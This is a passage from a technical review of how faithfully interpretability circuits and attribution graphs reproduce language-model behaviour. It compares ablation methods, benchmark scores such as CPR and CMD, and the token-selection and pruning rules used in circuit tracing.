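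The other route begins in the first layer, where five heads alter the keys at the recipient's name, which later heads use to attend to it. Two of the five, 0.1 and 0.10, belong to the published circuit, but only at the second mention of the subject. With the altered keys, the name movers attend less to the correct name and the negative heads attend more to it. Patching these keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

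The three-step algorithm ignores the object, but here the object often determines which name scores higher. This may also help explain the failures with "the keys" in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, unless a third word scored highest on those prompts.

### Failures on individual prompts

Error agreement depends only on which candidate ranks first. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead compared whole output distributions, one prompt at a time. For each of three published circuits, they ran 1,000 normal prompts, took replacement values from comparison prompts, and calculated the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the model's. They examined the highest divergences as well as the mean.

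| Circuit | Mean KL (nats) | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python docstrings | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

These figures come from a version of the test in which the two prompts differed only as they had in the original data. For IOI, the prompts had the same place and object but different names. In one of the worst IOI cases, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and "Jacob gave a necklace to" someone. The model's top token is "Stephen", but the circuit makes "Jacob" at least 800 times as probable as "Stephen". In all ten of the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the circuit's top token is the subject. Measuring the logit difference between the names on each prompt separately would have exposed each of these failures.

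Eight of the ten cases involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are only three of the dataset's eight objects. The researchers suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The other two involve a basketball, so romance can't be the only factor, but the pattern is further evidence that the object matters.

The greater-than circuit did much better, and its worst cases fail in a different way. For an event that "lasted from the year 1520 to 15", the model's three most likely endings are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. The usual greater-than score counts all six as correct because they are later than 20. The circuit seems to lack the model's preference for round numbers, but the score can't show this even on a single prompt because it adds up the probabilities of all later years.

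In their main test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any normal prompt to borrow values from any comparison prompt, and the mean divergence for IOI rose to 5.15 nats. Some of these divergences look too high for the printed logits. In one case, the divergence is 13.5 nats even though the model and the circuit both rank the correct name first. The top token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so it can add at most about 11 nats to the divergence. The model gave the other tokens too little probability to account for the rest. The results with matched prompts are a safer basis for conclusions because they fit their printed logits.

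A search for worst cases also needs enough prompts, and the paper includes a formula for how many. For example, with 1,049 independent prompts, there is a 95% chance that the true 99th percentile is no higher than the sample's 99.5th. No sample can rule out a worse case among the remaining 1%.

### How the ablation changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the IOI circuit and the logit difference fixed and varied the ablation. The circuit's score fell when they ablated with values from single three-name prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position instead of sparing the positions the circuit specifies. It rose substantially when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions,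 had a median score well above 100%, so the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name was larger than the model's.

The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages, and it was higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence. The original study divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Dividing the two on each prompt and then averaging the ratios gave a much higher score.

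Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Dividing by a small logit difference can produce such outliers. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%, although the circuit is off by only about 2 logits. But the middle half of the scores also spanned as much as 50 percentage points, which a few near-zero denominators can't explain.

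Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task, illustrating this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection that carries it must be in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical value, so the connection looks unnecessary. Three search methods that had seemed to make mistakes on this model recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers judged them by the connections that resample ablation requires. Some of the apparent errors in comparisons with published circuits may have the same cause.

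For IOI, they suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation for those who want only what determines which name it chooses. The first group would also need a broader metric, because the logit difference between two names doesn't change when both logits rise equally.

Switching from mean to resample ablation raises the published IOI circuit's error agreement from 15.2% to 40.6%, but lowers its faithfulness from 0.956 to 0.644. Most of the increase in error agreement comes from the circuit choosing the subject more often in general. On equally close prompts that the model gets right, the circuit chooses the subject 28.7% of the time, up from 5.1%. The difference between its rates on matched errors and matched correct prompts is about 10 points with mean ablation and 11 with resample ablation.

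Tests of a circuit also differ in how many connections outside it they leave active. A search such as ACDC selects individual connections, but many tests keep all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of them was selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected connections.

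The researchers tested five Pythia models on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target. The researchers used ACDC to search for circuits on five sets of prompts, four with words of different frequency and one that mixed them. They then tested the core, the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five sets. Pythia 1.4B predicted the target on about 12% of prompts when they kept only the core connections, and on about 97% when they kept every outgoing connection of the core's components. This 85-point difference was the largest among the five models, and the smallest was 22 points.

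The 85 points apply to this stripped-down core. Complete ACDC circuits in the same model were 88% accurate with only their own connections, so source-level evaluation could add no more than 12 points. Narrow candidate sets didn't cause the problem, because a prediction counted as correct only if the target ranked first in the whole vocabulary. Keeping extra connections can lower a score, as Miller and colleagues found for the IOI logit difference, which negative heads can reduce.

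Makou and colleagues also found evidence that a connection missing from a circuit may not be an essential part of the mechanism. When they repeated a search three times in Pythia 1.4B on fresh prompts of the same kind, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, but the circuits did equally well on one another's test prompts. Many connections are apparently interchangeable, so the 63 connections added to the IOI circuit may be one of several sets that would recover its errors.

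### The scores of a shared benchmark

To compare search methods on the same terms, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A search method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark measures each circuit's normalised faithfulness *f*, based on a logit difference, and summarises the results in two scores, where *k* is the share of connections kept:

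CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, for *k* from 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is zero when every circuit has exactly the model's average logit difference. Mueller and colleagues patched connections one at a time in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Keeping the connections that helped most gave a CPR of 2.30, while keeping those with the largest effects in either direction gave a CMD of 0.02. Using separate metrics avoids counting a circuit as faithful when it outperforms the model.

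*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects that CMD punishes methods for finding components that hurt performance.

This 2025 paper argues that such components have large effects and so enter the circuit early, which lowers *f* and raises CMD. The objection is strongest for small circuits, where the helpful components that normally outweigh these components may still be missing. Researchers still report the score, for instance in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

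CMD gives little weight to small circuits, although these are the ones people hope to understand. Half of the integral covers circuits with more than half of the model's connections. At the sizes the benchmark samples, the circuit with 1% of the connections has a weight of only 0.0075, so if it recovered nothing, CMD would rise by less than 0.01. Random circuits score about 0.75, roughly what a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing until they included more than half of the model.

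*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes CMD as a test of whether a circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the model does. CMD compares average preferences, so a circuit can score nearly perfectly even when its individual answers differ from the model's. The Gemma circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested on ARC-Challenge had a CMD of 0.055, but the circuit with 1% of the connections failed to reproduce almost half of the model's errors.

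### Errors outside the candidate tokens

Zhang and colleagues define an error on the indirect object identification (IOI) task as a preference for the wrong one of two names. A prompt on which the model writes "the" can therefore count as correct, and a circuit gets full credit on that prompt if it ranks the correct name, "Mary", above "John".

The benchmark's figures show how common such prompts can be. Mueller and colleagues measured IOI accuracy on 1,000 test prompts both by what the model writes when it always picks the most likely token and by which of the two names it ranks higher.

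| Model | Writes the right name | Ranks the right name higher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 100% |

On these prompts, GPT-2 small fails to write the right name about 80 times in 1,000, but it ranks the wrong name above the right one at most about five times. Llama fails about 290 times. In nearly all of these failures, the model ranks a third token first. A test of whether the circuit and the model make the same errors would count these cases as successes if it compared only the two names.

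The multiple-choice tasks don't have this problem in the larger models. Gemma's accuracy on ARC-Challenge is 59% when scored on what it writes and 60% when scored by ranking the answer letters, so the errors that circuits miss there are errors in what the model would write.

A circuit's top prediction can also fall outside the candidate answers when the model's does not. In one of the freely mixed pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, Tiffany and Sean are at a house, and the prompt ends with "Sean gave a basketball to". The model clearly favours "Tiffany". The circuit's top three tokens are "them", "the" and "Tiffany", with "them" about six times as probable as "Tiffany". "Sean" ranks below all three, so a comparison of only the two names would show the circuit agreeing with the model.

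The ablation is a likely cause of this failure. In the comparison prompt, Samuel and Gregory are at a house and a third person, William, gives a snack away, so "them" is a natural continuation. The ablated components' replacement values, which come from that prompt, probably pushed the circuit's output toward "them". The narrow measure would have hidden the failure but didn't cause it. Repeating the test with another comparison prompt would help show whether "them" comes from the replacement values or from something the circuit lacks.

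The two agreement scores could cover these cases without a new formula if researchers expanded the candidate set to the whole vocabulary. The model's choice would then be the token it actually writes, and a circuit would have to reproduce "the" as well as "Mary". Researchers would have to separate out the harmless new errors, such as "her" for "Mary". They could then count separately the prompts on which a circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one and those on which it ranks the two names correctly but puts another word first. Restoring omitted heads, as Zhang and colleagues did for the first kind of failure, could test which components the second kind depends on.

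## How attribution graphs choose the tokens they explain

Most of the circuits described so far start from candidate tokens that a researcher picked. An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt that usually starts from the model's most probable output tokens and traces their logits back through the model's internal features to the words of the prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Anthropic's release announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal how a model reaches an output.

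### From a model to a graph

The graph's main units are features, not attention heads or whole MLPs. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers then substitute these features for the MLPs to build a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token.

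The replacement model's top token matched the original model's only half the time on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study, which adds back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer norm divisors at their values in the original run. The local model then produces exactly the original logits for the whole vocabulary. This match follows from how the local model is built, so it isn't evidence that the features work the way the original model does.

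With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the value

edge = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

One backward pass from a target gives all the edges that lead into it. The researchers run these passes from the selected logits first, then from the features. Besides features, prompt tokens and logits, the graph contains error nodes, which represent the differences that the researchers added back. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them.

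### Three rules for selecting logits

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that selects the ten most likely next tokens or the smallest set with 95% of the probability, whichever is smaller. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limits to study whether generated code is correct. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces how models store and retrieve facts about users, and selects up to five tokens that cover at least 80% of the probability. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that writes descriptions of graphs automatically, uses the five most likely tokens, whatever their probabilities.

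Two invented distributions show how much these rules leave out. In the peaked one, the top five tokens have 90%, 6%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% of the probability. In the flat one, the top ten have 20%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 3%, 2% and 2%, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 37%. The last column uses a real distribution that Hanna and colleagues published for Gemma 2 2B on a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Its top five tokens are "Austin" (44.1%), "not" (7.7%), "the" (5.3%), "Texas" (4.1%) and "Fort" (3.6%).

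| Rule | Peaked: tokens kept, probability dropped | Flat: tokens kept, probability dropped | Dallas prompt: tokens kept, probability dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 tokens, 95% | 2 tokens, 4% | 10 tokens, 37% | 10 tokens, at least 17% |
| Up to 5 tokens, 80% | 1 token, 10% | 5 tokens, 51% | 5 tokens, 35% |
| Top 5 tokens | 5 tokens, 0.5% | 5 tokens, 51% | 5 tokens, 35% |

The first two rules reach their probability thresholds early on the peaked distribution, but on the flat one they reach the cap on the number of tokens first, so the nominal 95% coverage falls to 63%. The same happens on the Dallas prompt, where the top five tokens cover 64.8% and the next five can have at most 3.6% each, so ten tokens can cover at most 82.8%.

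A token outside the selected set may still share features with a token inside it. For example, features that promote city names in general would raise the logits of many unselected cities. The dropped probability measures how much of the output the graph doesn't trace directly, so it may be larger than the share of the mechanism that the graph misses.

The choice of prompts can also narrow what a token-selection rule covers. Mao and colleagues end each prompt partway through a structured answer, so that the next token should be a fact, a decision or a reply. They discard prompts where the top prediction is a quotation mark or a brace, and trace only cases where the model was right. Their graphs start from the model's own likely outputs, but this filtering has already removed its mistakes and many of its formatting choices.

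### How pruning weights the selected logits

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

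Each path counts by the product of its edges. A node's score is then its influence on each selected logit, weighted by that token's probability:

score(node) = Σ P(token) × B(token, node), summed over the selected tokens

The researchers keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the total score, then prune the edges between them. They use absolute values, so a feature that lowers a token's logit counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

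The 80% that pruning keeps includes only influence on the selected logits. If ten tokens cover 63% of the output probability, the calculation leaves out the other 37%, and the pruned graph still counts as keeping 80%.

Weighting by probability can also remove the explanation of a token that the rule selected. On the milk-bottle prompt from the TransformerLens tutorial, the five-token, 80% rule would select "Mary", "the", "John" and "them". "Mary" would have 84% of the weight, and the other three would share the remaining 16%. If the paths to all four tokens are about equally long, pruning to 80% of the influence could delete every feature that contributes only to "the", "John" or "them".

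Arora and colleagues add up the five logits without weighting them by probability, and keep the neurons whose effect on the sum exceeds a threshold. A token with 1% of the probability therefore counts as much as one with 90%. A neuron that raises the "Mary" logit by 1 and lowers the "John" logit by 1 has no effect on the sum, so the threshold would exclude it, even though a logit difference would reveal it. Their system also records each neuron's effect on each of the five logits separately, but only for neurons that pass the threshold.

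### What the graphs recover

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues' research model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. The graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features had a large effect on the "basketball" logit.

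A circuit for why the model outputs "basketball" rather than "football" would include the second path but miss the first to the extent that the first raises the scores of both words equally. The graph includes both paths, so it covers why the model names a sport as well as why it names basketball.

Attribution graphs recover this general part because they don't subtract one logit from another. Tracing a single token can be enough. When Ameisen and colleagues traced only the token "DAG" after "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph included features that respond to being inside an acronym, as well as features for the individual letters.

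Researchers can lose the general part again when they simplify a graph for publication. Ameisen and colleagues say their diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that mark a prompt as a mathematics problem. They don't measure how much of the output the simplified diagrams account for. One way they suggest automating this step is to ignore features that are active on every prompt in a family, which would exclude much the same components as patching between two similar prompts.

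### Tracing from a difference or another target

The circuit-tracer library can also trace from any function of the logits, including the difference between two. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* documents a version of the package that accepts specific logits or directions as custom targets. A direction need not correspond to a token, so a researcher could trace from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, for instance.

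The target determines which features get credit. Suppose a "say a sport" feature adds 3 to the logits of both "basketball" and "football", and a Jordan feature adds 2 to "basketball" and subtracts 1 from "football". A third feature adds 1 to every logit, which changes no probabilities.

| Target | "Say a sport" feature | Jordan feature | Feature that raises every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "basketball" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
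| "Basketball" minus the vocabulary average | about 3 | about 2 | 0 |
| "Basketball" minus "football" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "Basketball" plus "football" | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting the vocabulary average removes credit for the feature that has no effect on the output, but keeps almost all the credit for the sport feature, because few words in the vocabulary are sports. Subtracting "football" removes credit for the sport feature too, which deliberately returns to the narrow question of why the model favored its answer over "football".

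Attributing to separate logits preserves more information than attributing to their difference. Since the edges are linear, a researcher who has the unpruned edges into "basketball" and "football" can subtract them later to get the edges into the difference. The separate edges can't be recovered from the difference, because a difference of zero could mean that a feature raises both logits by 3 or affects neither. But the subtraction requires both words to be selected. On a peaked distribution, the five-token, 80% rule may keep only one, and the researcher would then have to add the other by hand.

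Tests of a graph can also use a narrow measure. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group the features in Gemma 2 2B's graphs by concept. They then suppress the groups for one answer, amplify those for another, and check whether the new answer's first token appears in the text the model writes. They also subtract the highest logit among the dataset's other answers from the new answer's logit, and take the largest difference at any point in the text.

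For questions about state capitals, the average margin was +6.15 and the new answer appeared in 72.8% of cases. For painters' first names, the margin was still +3.45, but the new answer appeared in only 18.9%. The new name often scored higher than the other painters' names even when the model didn't write it.

### Influence that the graphs leave unexplained

Ameisen and colleagues use error nodes to measure part of what a graph misses, with two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from sources other than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of all influence on the selected logits that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Features that researchers leave out when pruning or grouping also count as errors.

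| Graph | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, "Examiner interviews are available via", cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Same prompt, a separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Dallas prompt, 458 features grouped automatically | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Same prompt, 21 features chosen by people | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Even in the graph that does best on the stricter score, 39% of the influence on the selected logits comes from error nodes. In the graph that people annotated, 70% comes from errors or from features they left out. Making a graph smaller so that it is easier to read also lowers its completeness. On another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. These scores exclude tokens that the selection rule dropped, so a graph could score 1 on both while tracing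 only 63% of the output.

Error nodes can hide what caused the output being explained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see refusal features at the start of the reply but couldn't trace what had activated them.

Mao and colleagues' replacement model had the same top token as the original model on 97% to 99% of prompts, a much better match than Ameisen and colleagues report. But Mao and colleagues' prompts tightly constrain the next token, while Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy predictions from their test, so the two results don't show which transcoders are better.

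Attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed without explaining them, and neither score measures this gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these. Hanna and colleagues point to later work by Kamath and colleagues that extends the tracing to attention.

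This gap would be serious for the IOI task, where the S-inhibition heads make GPT-2 small favour "Mary" by changing where the name movers attend. A standard attribution graph would treat that attention as given, so it could show "Mary" being copied to the output but not why the model copied "Mary" rather than "John". It might explain much of the preference for names over other words but miss the main step in choosing between them. Freezing the layer norm divisor similarly hides most of the effect of entropy neurons.

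By default, the graphs also show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress features that lead to a "can't answer" response, so the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Researchers still need a well-chosen comparison prompt to find this kind of mechanism.

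Each graph also covers only one position in the output, so a longer answer needs several. He et al. build one for each line of code, although most lines contain many tokens. They train a classifier to detect incorrect lines from properties of these graphs, including the unexplained influence of error nodes. For Python it scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.51 for measures based on the output probabilities. The classifier combines many properties, so the score doesn't show how much the unexplained influence contributes.

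### Testing influence by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence scores by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the KL divergence of the output from normal. Influence predicted the divergence better than a feature's activation or its direct effect on the logits. A feature's influence on other features also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating it. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers.

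Other tests suggest that the highest-scoring features aren't enough to control the output. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed the top three, five or ten features from circuit-tracer at amplified values and then altered the prompt. Gemma 2 2B kept its original next token in 31% to 50% of cases. It did so in about 92% of cases with their own method, which usually needs only one or two features on the sentiment task. But their method searches for features that pass this same test, and a feature that can force a token when amplified isn't necessarily the one that normally produces it.

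Birardi and Paulo's results support the same conclusion. With Dallas as the new target, amplifying their concept groups changed the model's answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states. Amplifying features chosen by influence alone, about 100 at a time, did so for only 6.
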